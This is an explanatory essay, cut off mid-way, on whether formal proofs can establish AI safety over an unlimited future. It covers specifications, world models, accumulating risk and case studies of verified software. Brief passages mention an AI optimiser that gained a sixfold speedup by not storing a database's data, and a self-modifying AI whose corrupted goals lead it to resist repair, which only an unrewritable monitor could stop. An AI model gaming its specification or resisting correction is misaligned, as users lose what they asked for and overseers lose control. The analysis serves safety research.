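# Can AI safety be proved for an open-ended future?

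## What does a proof of safety prove?

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a model of a system meets a written specification. Computer scientists laid its foundations in the 1960s and have since used it on compilers and operating-system kernels. Most of what we know about an AI system comes from running it and watching what it does, which leaves open how it will behave in untested cases. *Position: Formal Methods are the Principled Foundation of Safe AI* argues that formal methods offer a stronger kind of trust than bug hunting or benchmarks. Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" would extend these methods to AI systems that act in the world. Proof looks most attractive for safety claims with no end date, because nobody can watch a system forever, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many cases, as proofs about all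 whole numbers do.

A verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. In an example from Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the specification for a milk delivery route is to make one delivery at every store over the shortest total distance, while the program has to spell out the turns. The proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system, its surroundings and how each action changes them. The part that describes the surroundings is called the world model. No model can include every detail of the real world, as *Computational Logic* (2017) notes, so the engineer has to pick the aspects that matter most. The proof is a chain of logical steps showing that everything the model allows satisfies the specification.

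Such chains can be far too long for a person to check carefully, so a small program called a proof checker does it, accepting a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The proof system Lean has a minimal kernel that does nothing except check finished proofs. The proofs can come from a mathematician, a search program or a language model that guesses, because an invalid proof fails the check.

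This arrangement reduces what people have to take on trust but doesn't eliminate it. They still have to trust everything a proof assumes without proving, called the trusted base, which includes the checker, the specification, and the models of the hardware and the world. For programs that come with a proof of their own safety, *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* reduces the code in the trusted base to a formal definition of safety and a small checker written in C. The Lean manual describes a strict procedure for checking proofs from possibly malicious sources with several independent checkers. Even this procedure assumes that the logic is sound, that no single bug affects all the checkers, and that the theorem was stated correctly. According to the manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

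A test, by contrast, runs the system on one case. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, says that testing makes "exists" claims and verification makes "for all" claims. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude turned tests into proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs rule out crashes and memory errors. They cover every possible twenty-byte input, for example, though there are more than 10⁴⁸ of these, too many to test. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes, inside a modelled processor and operating system.

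### A limit that holds for ever

An AI agent that buys things for a family might be required never to spend more than 2,000 euros in total. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a budget like this to explain a scheme in which an agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each purchase goes through. A simplified version that uses only arithmetic shows how the reasoning works.

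The model contains one number, *s*, the total spent so far, which starts at 0. The agent can only ask to pay a non-negative amount *q*. If *s* + *q* ≤ 2,000, a gate between the agent and the bank lets the payment through and the total becomes *s* + *q*. Otherwise nothing happens. The specification requires *s* ≤ 2,000 at all times.

Testing would be slow here, because three requests in whole euros, each between 1 and 2,000, already allow eight billion possible sequences, and the agent can make more than three. A proof instead uses an invariant, a property that always holds. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) explains that an invariant can be proved by induction if it is true initially and, whenever it is true before an action, it remains true afterwards. In this example, the specification itself can serve as the invariant.

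- **Start.** Before the agent has asked for anything, *s* = 0, and 0 ≤ 2,000.
- **Step.** Suppose *s* ≤ 2,000 at some moment, and the agent asks to pay *q*. If *s* + *q* is more than 2,000, the gate refuses and *s* stays where it was, still within the limit. If *s* + *q* ≤ 2,000, the new total is *s* + *q*, which is within the limit because the gate has just compared the two.

The limit holds before any requests, and the step shows that if it holds after some number of requests, it also holds after one more. It therefore holds after any number of requests, however large. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's character, because the step covers every possible *q*, including those that a fraudster in control of the agent would choose. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for their full scheme, by induction over the operations, and it applies whether or not a contract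 ever closes.

Real invariants are usually harder to find. Suppose the gate stores only the remaining allowance, *r*, and approves any payment up to *r*. Then "*s* ≤ 2,000" holding before a payment doesn't guarantee that it holds afterward, because it allows *s* = 1,900 and *r* = 500, where an approved payment could break the limit. The proof needs the stronger invariant that *s* + *r* = 2,000 and *r* is never negative. Every approved payment preserves this, since it takes *q* from *r* and adds it to *s*.

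### The fee

Suppose next that the payment company adds a 40-euro fee to every payment, and that the model's author did not think of fees. The agent books three hotel nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros. The gate works exactly as described and the recorded total is 1,900 euros, but the family's account is down by 2,020. An agent that split its purchases into one-euro payments could make 2,000 of them and incur 80,000 euros in fees without *s* ever passing the limit.

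The proof is still valid, and a checker would still accept it, but the theorem is about *s*, which is no longer the amount of money that leaves the account. Making one real payment and checking the bank statement would have revealed the fee. *Computational Logic* calls it a misconception that formal proof removes the need for testing. Cases like this support that view, because a test on the real account includes the fee even if nobody thought of it.

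The repair is straightforward once somebody knows about fees. In the payment ledger that Ciliberto and colleagues work through, the system first reserves a maximum amount for each payment, then asks the provider to issue a payment instruction capped at that maximum. If *a* is the total actually charged and *b* is the total reserved, the gate keeps *b* ≤ 2,000 and the caps give *a* ≤ *b*, so *a* ≤ 2,000. But *a* ≤ *b* depends on the provider never charging more under an instruction than its cap, including fees and retries. The proof assumes this condition but cannot guarantee it, so the provider has to keep to it for as long as the claim is supposed to hold.

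So "for ever" combines two different demands. The system must stay safe over endless time, and it must stay safe when new kinds of events occur. Induction covers endless time, and it also covers new instances of a familiar kind. A merchant founded fifty years from now, selling something nobody has yet imagined, will still ask for some amount *q*, and the induction step covers every *q*. But the proof doesn't cover events that its model can't express, such as a fee, a subscription that renews itself or a loan in the family's name.

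### What makes a future open-ended

For AI safety, an open-ended future has four relevant features. It has no end date. New kinds of situation arise in it. The AI system changes through updates, retraining or replacement by a successor. Other agents, human or artificial, adapt to what the system does.

Of these, only the missing end date is harmless. The fee example showed that a new kind of situation can let charges escape the limit. Changes to the system can also take it outside the proof above, which covered only one rule for the gate. A later version with another rule needs its own proof, unless the original model already described which changes may occur. Adaptation is worse than ordinary bad luck because the changes are not random. Because the limit on the recorded total works, merchants who notice that fees escape it have a reason to cut their prices and raise their fees, which makes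 the recorded total drift away from the real one.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for software in general, certifying a model as permanently adequate would require anticipating every future change that could affect the program. Workloads, hardware, organisations and adversaries all shift after a program goes into use, and its use may change how people behave.

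Krentsel and colleagues give a counterexample, an 8-bit adder, which is a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and drops whatever exceeds that range. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and its specification fits on one line. They accept that one can certify that nothing relevant is missing for that one property, correct addition. Anyone who also cares about the circuit's timing, power consumption or heat tolerance has to extend both the model and the specification, and may then doubt again whether something relevant is missing. An AI system acting freely in an economy is very different from the adder, though some of its parts, such as the arithmetic of a spending gate, may be fairly similar to it.

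### Three links to the world

A proof of safety shows that a model of a system meets a specification. To conclude that the real system is safe, we also need to know that the system matches the model, that the model matches the world, and that the specification matches what people want. The proof can't establish any of these by itself.

Further proofs can shorten the link from system to model more than any other link. The model has to correctly describe a chip executing compiled code. By 2009, the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had proved that its source code met its specification. They later extended the result to the compiled program, so the compiler no longer had to be trusted. Some unproved layer always remains underneath. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how a programmer tested a verified compression program with many generated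 inputs and found a memory error in the supporting software below it. Below the software is the hardware, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) points out that every physical device is prone to failure. Alpha particles, for example, cause a steady stream of memory errors.

Showing that a model fits the world is a different order of difficulty. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Smith finds no reason to think that a proof of the station's program would have prevented the alarm. The program had not failed in terms of its model, but the model was too simple in a way that mattered.

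A bigger model would have included the moon, but enlarging a model cannot prove that nothing relevant is missing. Krentsel and colleagues explain that this claim concerns what lies outside the model, so no reasoning inside the model can establish it, and the same question arises about each larger model. The model need not match the world in every detail. Ciliberto and colleagues allow theirs to include events that never happen, provided it includes every event that can. Even that weaker condition is hard to meet. The seL4 proof of confidentiality covers the routes for leaking information that appear in its formal model, but it excludes timing channels, where an attacker infers a secret from how long an operation takes. The developers leave those to empirical methods.

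Even a simple program can meet its specification without doing what people want. Smith imagines one that splits a number *C* into two factors, with the specification that *A* × *B* = *C*. The programmer proves it correct, enters 14 and gets back 1 and 14. If the specification is revised to forbid the factor 1, a correct program may still return −1 and −14. Krentsel and colleagues report a more serious version of the same mistake. An AI optimiser was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database, and achieved a sixfold speedup by not storing the data. The values in the benchmark were predictable, so the program regenerated them on demand, and nobody had specified that it must keep the data users gave it.

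Careful drafting and worked examples can catch many such omissions, but no proof can show that they have caught them all. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) makes this point about programs that apply the law. A proof can relate one formula to another, but at some point a person has to judge whether a formula matches what was intended.

Smith wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", since a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. That term is logically accurate, but it perhaps undersells the result. The proof about the gate ruled out infinitely many ways of overspending, and writing down a model often prompts somebody to ask about fees. Smith grants the second point. In 1985, verification could handle programs of several hundred lines. It now handles vastly larger ones, but it still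 shows only that a model meets its specification. Keles, writing after this progress, asks people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they have verified, of what, and on which assumptions. For the family's agent, that statement would be that the gate keeps total charges within 2,000 euros, provided that every charge passes through it and none exceeds its recorded cap.

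## Why would a claim about the far future need more than testing?

The spending gate rules out failure at every step if its assumptions hold. Most safety claims are weaker and leave a small chance of failure in each period, and these chances add up over a long enough future.

### How small risks accumulate

Let *p*₁ be the probability that a system fails in the first period, *p*₂ the probability that it fails in the second after surviving the first, and so on. Its chance of surviving *k* periods is

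(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₖ).

Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 every year. Over a human lifetime, that comes to less than 1%. Over 10,000 years, the chance of survival is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, and over 100,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000. If the risk is instead 1% in the first century and halves every century after that, the chance of survival is 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × …, which levels off at about 98%.

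These two systems differ only in what happens after the first century. Watching them for a hundred years would hardly help to tell them apart, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year also adds up to about 1% over that time.

If no single period brings certain failure, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks for all periods add up to a finite number. If the risk in a period is *p*, the chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*, which is never more than *e* to the power −*p*. The chance of surviving every period is therefore at most *e* to the power of minus the total risk, which falls to zero if the total grows without limit. If the total is finite, the risks after a late enough date add up to as little as we like, and the chance of failing after that date is at most their sum. In the halving example, the total risk is 2%, so the chance of survival is at least 98%.

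So a claim about an unlimited future needs a reason why the risk is zero or will keep falling fast enough, not just evidence that the risk is low.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced a milder version of this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure. Each aircraft also has many critical systems, and each system adds to the risk.

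Software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either right or wrong on each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the failures look random from outside. If each input has probability *p* of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure in *n* inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

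Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then calculated how long a test would have to run for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Seeing a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies. Even then, one failure would be too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

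Testing would still take too long if testers fixed each bug they found and extrapolated the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. Even if that trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The later bugs take longer to find because the common ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

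Slow systems are an exception, provided the test inputs resemble the real ones. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. Developers could similarly run an AI system that makes a few weighty decisions through simulated ones at high speed. For inputs from the next century, however, they would have to trust a simulator, which is a world model with all the difficulties described in the previous section. The failure probability may also change over time. Butler and Finelli note that testers would then have to estimate it separately for every moment of interest, which takes even more testing.

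### What a clean record is worth

Passing a thousand tests is some evidence that a system is safe, and we can use Bayesian statistics to work out how much. Suppose the tests are independent and the system fails each one with the same unknown probability *q*. Before testing, we treat all values of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior.

For a given *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *q*, that is

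∫₀¹ (1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *m* clean trials is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of *m* more clean trials, given that *n* have already gone well:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

After 999 clean trials, the chance of another 1,000 clean trials is 1,000/2,000, or one half. The chance of another million is about 0.1%. Littlewood and Strigini derive the continuous-time version: a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failure has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for *t* more. A clean record therefore gives even odds of another equally long one. With testing alone, even odds of a billion hours without failure would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first.

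The rule about adding up risks also applies to this formula. After *n* clean trials, the risk on the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). Every success lowers that risk, but so slowly that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. The predicted chance of surviving for ever is therefore zero, however long the record.

An observer who knows more could start from a more favourable prior. Littlewood and Strigini considered somebody who has watched a system run for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running for a million. In one of their worked cases, this person had to believe before the test that the chance was already 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

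The belief then has to come from somewhere else, such as the developers' track record. But if a team has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance of success on the next, and a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is enormous by aviation standards. Combining the track record with the test helps a little. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate complex software at these levels, and they didn't expect better statistics to provide one, because there was too little evidence. They noted that this was why the guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical target for software errors.

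### The chance of no faults at all

The uniform prior spreads belief over every value of *q*, so it gives no weight to *q* being exactly 0. This is sensible for a mechanical part, because everything physical breaks eventually. But a program can be correct, in which case its *q* is 0.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, build on this possibility. They define a fault as anything in the software that would make it violate its safety requirements in the setting where it is used. Let *P* be the probability that the software has no faults. Software with no faults survives any number of demands, so the chance of surviving any period is at least *P*. They imagine a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor could show either that it fails at most once in 100,000 demands or that it has a 90%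 probability of having no faults. The second claim would give the same assurance over ten billion demands.

Clean trials raise this floor. A system without faults passes *n* trials for certain. If we keep the uniform prior for systems that do have faults, such a system passes with probability 1/(*n* + 1). Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of no faults after *n* clean trials:

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)/(*n* + 1)).

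With *P* = 50% and 999 clean trials, this is 0.5/0.5005, or about 99.9%. With *P* = 1% and the same number of clean trials, it is 0.01/0.01099, or about 91%. These are also the chances that the system will never fail, because on these assumptions any system with a fault eventually fails.

| Prior probability of no faults | Chance of 1,000 more clean trials (uniform prior for faulty systems) | Chance of surviving for ever (same prior) | Chance of surviving for ever (worst case) |
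|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 95.5% | 91% | 1% |
| 50% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 50% |

Comparing the rows gives the best statistical case for proof. No amount of testing supports any claim about an unlimited future unless there is some initial probability that the system is perfect, but if that probability is even 1%, a modest test seems to support a strong claim. A proof can supply this initial probability because it bears directly on whether faults exist, while running the system only shows that they are rare.

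The 91% is far too optimistic. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's caution deceptive. Under that prior, a faulty system fails half the time on average, so 999 clean trials nearly rule such a system out. If the typical fault causes a failure only once in a million trials, nearly every faulty system also passes the test, and the 1% chance that the system is fault-free stays at about 1%. Faults that rare are plausible, given the ones that surfaced every 5,000 years. The last column of the table gives the worst case over all priors for faulty systems, where the floor for an unlimited future is *P*.

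A clean record supports a stronger claim about a limited period. If *P* is 50% and a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without failure, then even in the worst case the chance of another year without failure is above 80%. As the period grows, this minimum falls back towards 50%, because a system that has never failed may still contain a fault that nothing has yet triggered. A claim about the far future therefore depends mostly on *P*, which assessors have to justify by analysing the system and how its developers built it. Strigini and Povyakalo admit that the data for doing so are scarce.

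A proof is one part of the evidence used to estimate *P*. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call software "possibly perfect" if it may never fail critically, however long people use it. Their list of suitable evidence includes a formal specification, good grounds for thinking that it captures the critical properties, a proof that the program meets it, and a clean record in tests. Doubts about the specification lower *P*, as do doubts about the code. Even a valid proof doesn't make *P* equal to 1, because the whole trusted base still has to be right.

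Littlewood and Rushby were mainly interested in pairing a complex system with a simple one. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a main protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired backup, and either can shut the reactor down. One can't just multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail, because an emergency that one fails to handle is likely to be hard for the other too. But whether the backup is perfect is a fact about its design and doesn't change from one emergency to the next. Littlewood and Rushby proved that, if assessors know both numbers, the chance of both systems failing in a given emergency is at most the chance that the main system fails times the chance that the backup is imperfect. With 1 in 1,000 for the main system and, say, 1 in 100 for the backup, the limit is 1 in 100,000. The chance that both ever fail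 together, over any number of emergencies, is at most 1 in 100.

The family's shopping agent and its gate have a similar structure. The gate is simple enough that someone could plausibly claim it is perfect, which nobody would claim about the agent.

This reasoning requires fewer assumptions about the future than relying on a clean record does. A clean record predicts further success only if situations keep arising about as often as before, whereas a system with no faults can handle those situations however often each one arises. But as Strigini and Povyakalo state, the claim that a system has no faults carries over to a new use only when the range of demands and the required responses are the same. An open-ended future breaks that condition, as the 40-euro fee did for the gate.

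Suppose each century brings some chance of a new kind of demand that the system handles disastrously. We then have to multiply the floor *P* by the chance of getting through all those centuries, which is a product like the one at the start of this section. That product goes to zero unless the new risks add up to a finite number, and the proof gives no reason to expect that they will.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

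The system may change as well as its surroundings. Strigini and Povyakalo treat a repaired program as a new product, whose probability of having no faults must be assessed again. Most software is repaired occasionally, but an AI system that improves its own code might change it millions of times. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the system's goals, there would be a 37% chance that the goals were intact after a million rewrites.

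In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, responds to people who think safe AI is impossible because a powerful system could rewrite its code and remove any constraint. His first reply is that being able to change its goals doesn't give a system a reason to do so. Someone who doesn't want people to die would not knowingly swallow a pill that made murder enjoyable. The system might still change its goals by mistake, and proof is meant to guard against that.

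Yudkowsky's model is the design of computer chips, which engineers can't patch after manufacture. To verify a chip with 155 million transistors, a person chooses the intermediate steps of a proof, a theorem-proving program fills in the details, and a simple checker examines the result. A proof checked this way is as trustworthy with ten billion steps as with ten. An AI might check changes to its own code in the same way. Yudkowsky offers this as one way a system could keep its goals through many rewrites, but the chapter doesn't develop the idea further.

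Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post introducing a paper on research with Marcello Herreshoff, makes the argument about accumulating risk explicit. It describes the aim as avoiding a significant new and independent chance of catastrophe with every modification, which does not require absolute safety. Testing each new version on a sample of problems adds such a chance every time, because each version may have a flaw that its own sample misses. If each rewrite is instead proved to have the property in question, using the same axioms every time, then all the rewrites have it as long as the axioms are true. If an axiom is false, many rewrites may go wrong, but a 1% doubt about the axioms is still a 1% doubt after a million rewrites.

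This is the floor *P* again, with a sequence of programs instead of one. The post limits the claim to certain kinds of modification at some stages of development. It argues that proof is suitable because early rewriting takes place inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. The argument is therefore about changes to the system, and it offers no protection against something like the fee.

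Later work at MIRI concerned what a system would have to prove. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares about agents that reason about smarter successors. An agent can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart. It has to rely on general statements about the successor, much as the proof about the gate covers every payment without listing any. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would act on formal proofs alone, but considered proof the best formal model then available for this kind of reasoning. An agent that tries to prove its successors trustworthy also meets an obstacle in logic itself, which a later section explains. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin has since argued for a practical version, in which every change a program makes to itself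 must carry a proof. Amin returns to the idea because of progress in verification and language models.

### When errors can be corrected

Treating the future as a million independent chances of disaster assumes that mistakes can't be repaired. People make mistakes constantly and repair most of them, and an AI system or its overseers might be able to repair the system's mistakes too.

An invented example shows how much correcting errors later could help. Suppose that each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing an error, that each later check has a 10% chance of finding and repairing a given error, and that an error does permanent harm only if it survives 100 checks. About 1 error in 38,000 would last that long. A million rewrites would introduce around 1,000 errors, but the chance of avoiding permanent harm would still be about 97%. If every error did permanent harm at once, there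 would be practically no chance of avoiding it. So the claim that a self-modifying system needs near-certainty at every step is too strong for any fixed number of steps. The claim is more plausible in the very long run, because correction in this example makes the risk per rewrite much smaller but leaves it constant. After a billion rewrites we should expect about 27 permanent failures, so the checks would have to keep improving for the system to stay safe forever.

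The errors also need not be independent. If they mostly share a cause, such as a bad procedure for vetting changes, then getting through the early rewrites is evidence that the cause is absent, and the later risks fall. Proof is one way to link failures like this, but there are others. Suppose somebody can define a danger score that is never negative and that, whatever has happened so far, is not expected to rise at the next step. Mathematicians call such a process a supermartingale, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%, even over unlimited time and with chance involved in every step. This is a serious alternative to proving each rewrite safe, but somebody still has to show that the score isn't expected to rise at any future step, which requires a model of what the future steps can be.

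Dependence can also do harm. Several AI systems could watch one another, so that the others could contain any one that went wrong. This works well if they go wrong separately. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. Copies of a single AI model would presumably share even more weaknesses.

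Whether a system corrects an error can depend on what the error damages. If a rewrite introduces a bug in the system's arithmetic, the system still has good reason to find it. In his post, Yudkowsky is most concerned about code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals. After an error there, the system may no longer regard the change as an error, and it may resist repair. MIRI did not rely on preventing every such mistake, and Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a separate section on designs that tolerate errors. If the system's goals change, the correction has to come from something the system cannot rewrite, such as a simple monitor that can stop it. The chance that the monitor itself is perfect then limits how far ahead anyone can promise safety.

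## What have proofs about real software achieved, and what did they miss?

We can judge partly from past proofs how much a proof raises the probability that a program has no faults. Researchers have proved properties of working programs for decades, and in 2026 AI systems began writing such proofs in large numbers, so there are now many to examine.

### Two projects from late 2026

Programmers often look for crashes by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs. Many open-source projects keep harnesses, small test programs that pass these inputs to the library being tested. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, based their no-crash proofs of October 2026 on 239 harnesses from the 123 libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design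 with a public instruction set. Software generates the statement to be proved, Claude writes a proof in the proof system Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it. Within the 64-megabyte limit, each theorem rules out crashes, memory errors, endless loops and failures of the program's internal checks, however the modelled operating system responds.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, including roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The work also found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some bugs appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach. When Claude found a bug, it patched the library and proved the theorem for the patched version.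 A patch could prevent crashes just by removing functionality, so the developers penalised and audited patches.

The theorems assume that their models are accurate and that each program runs as a single thread on RISC-V. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. Leip (2026) reports a proof of the same general kind for one x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last.

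In November Google DeepMind published proofs about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes well beyond ruling out crashes and proves several security properties, including forward secrecy (somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become private again after a theft). DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, or check them by reading, which is about one line in 250. Those lines state the security properties and describe how AArch64 processors, the kind in most phones, execute instructions.

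*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) collects reports that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. Human experts reviewed every specification. The researchers also tested the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, and it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This was a valuable control because a specification too weak to rule anything out would have let the old versions pass.

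The proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging rather than all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels such as timing, which the seL4 proof of confidentiality also excludes. Spyware on a phone could read messages off the screen even if every theorem about libsignal is true.

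### What such proofs used to cost

Verifying a program the size of the seL4 kernel used to take experts years. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim and colleagues. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that verifying the C code exposed 144 bugs, after testing and use had exposed 16.

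The other landmark is CompCert, a compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French institute Inria wrote and verified. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and a bug in it can introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct. Leroy proved that CompCert's translation preserves the meaning of the source program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. In 2009 Leroy wrote that the work had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof.

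AI has cut the labour of verification but made the proofs longer. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, and found 11 bugs in it. Their proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for every line of the kernel. The seL4 proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C.

### Attacking proved code

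The best evidence that verification works comes from people who tried to break verified programs. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported that they had fed random C programs to ordinary compilers and found more than 325 bugs, many of which silently produced wrong code. They also tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors in its verified parts, though they did find some in the unverified part that read the source code.

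Later attacks had similar results. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports no memory errors in the proved code across 105 million runs of a verified compression program. Besides the fault in the supporting software, the runs exposed a crash in the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything.

*Keel* (2026) directly compares a verified and an unverified program that do the same job. Both are checkers for the Linux kernel, which has to decide whether to accept a small program that comes with a certificate of its safety. The researchers fed the two checkers about 64 million corrupted certificates. The verified checker never crashed, hung or misused memory. In the unverified checker, fuzzing exposed five of the bugs that the researchers catalogued, including two that no other method had found.

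On this evidence, proved code has very few of the faults its proof excludes, and most problems with verified systems have other causes.

### Specifications that left something out

Lim and colleagues constructed a library with a bug that a no-crash proof would miss. The library lets a program read a file in pieces. It should limit each read to the data that remains, but instead limits each read to the length of the whole file. If a program twice asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte file, the first read is fine and the second runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, so Anthropic's method could prove that it never crashes. It would be wrong to assume from this proof that every other use of the library is safe, because any program that reads twice could trigger the bug.

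Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that can make any legal sequence of calls to a library, and have released them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder than proofs about existing ones, most of which fix the sequence in advance. Because the sequence can be any length and earlier calls can affect later ones, the proofs need an invariant, as the spending gate did.

SP1 Hypercube is a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and issues a short cryptographic certificate that the program ran correctly, so others can check the certificate instead of repeating the work. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified the correctness of 62 RISC-V instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that SP1 then failed two of 64 standard RISC-V tests. One failure involved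 an instruction that SP1 had never implemented, and the other involved JALR, one of the 62 verified instructions.

The RISC-V instruction JALR adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to 0, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 leaves out the step that sets the digit to 0 and requires the sum itself to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to address 1,000, but SP1 rejects the step. The theorem about JALR is true, but it assumes that the sum is a multiple of 4, in which case the last digit is already 0 and the missing step makes no difference. Some legal programs violate that assumption, although compilers rarely produce them.

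The theorems also prove less than the word "correctness" suggests. They show that any step SP1 accepts is right, but not that SP1 accepts every right step, and the bug is a right step that it rejects. Gunton would have called the result "soundness". Each theorem covers only a single instruction, and the announcement listed the machinery that joins the steps together as unverified. One axiom is that an optional memory-protection feature is off, so the theorems would not apply if it were on.

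The attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, did far more damage. When a device joins a network, it and the router exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm who the other is. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens nevertheless showed in 2017 how to read traffic encrypted under WPA2.

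The device starts using the key after the third message. It encrypts each packet with the key and a counter value that must never repeat under that key. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the router gets no reply and sends the third again. The device then reinstalls the same key and resets its counter. New packets reuse the counter values of old ones, and an attacker who compares them can recover their contents. The key stayed secret and both parties were who they claimed to be, so the 2005 theorem still held. But its model had no step for installing a key, and nobody had required that this happen only once. The false premise was that a secret key and confirmed identities were enough to keep the traffic private.

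Even a specification that looks like pure mathematics can contain mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a verified cryptography library, and reported two errors in the mathematical description of an encryption standard and one in a proof documented as complete. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with the developers, who had written that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

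### Computers that did not match the model

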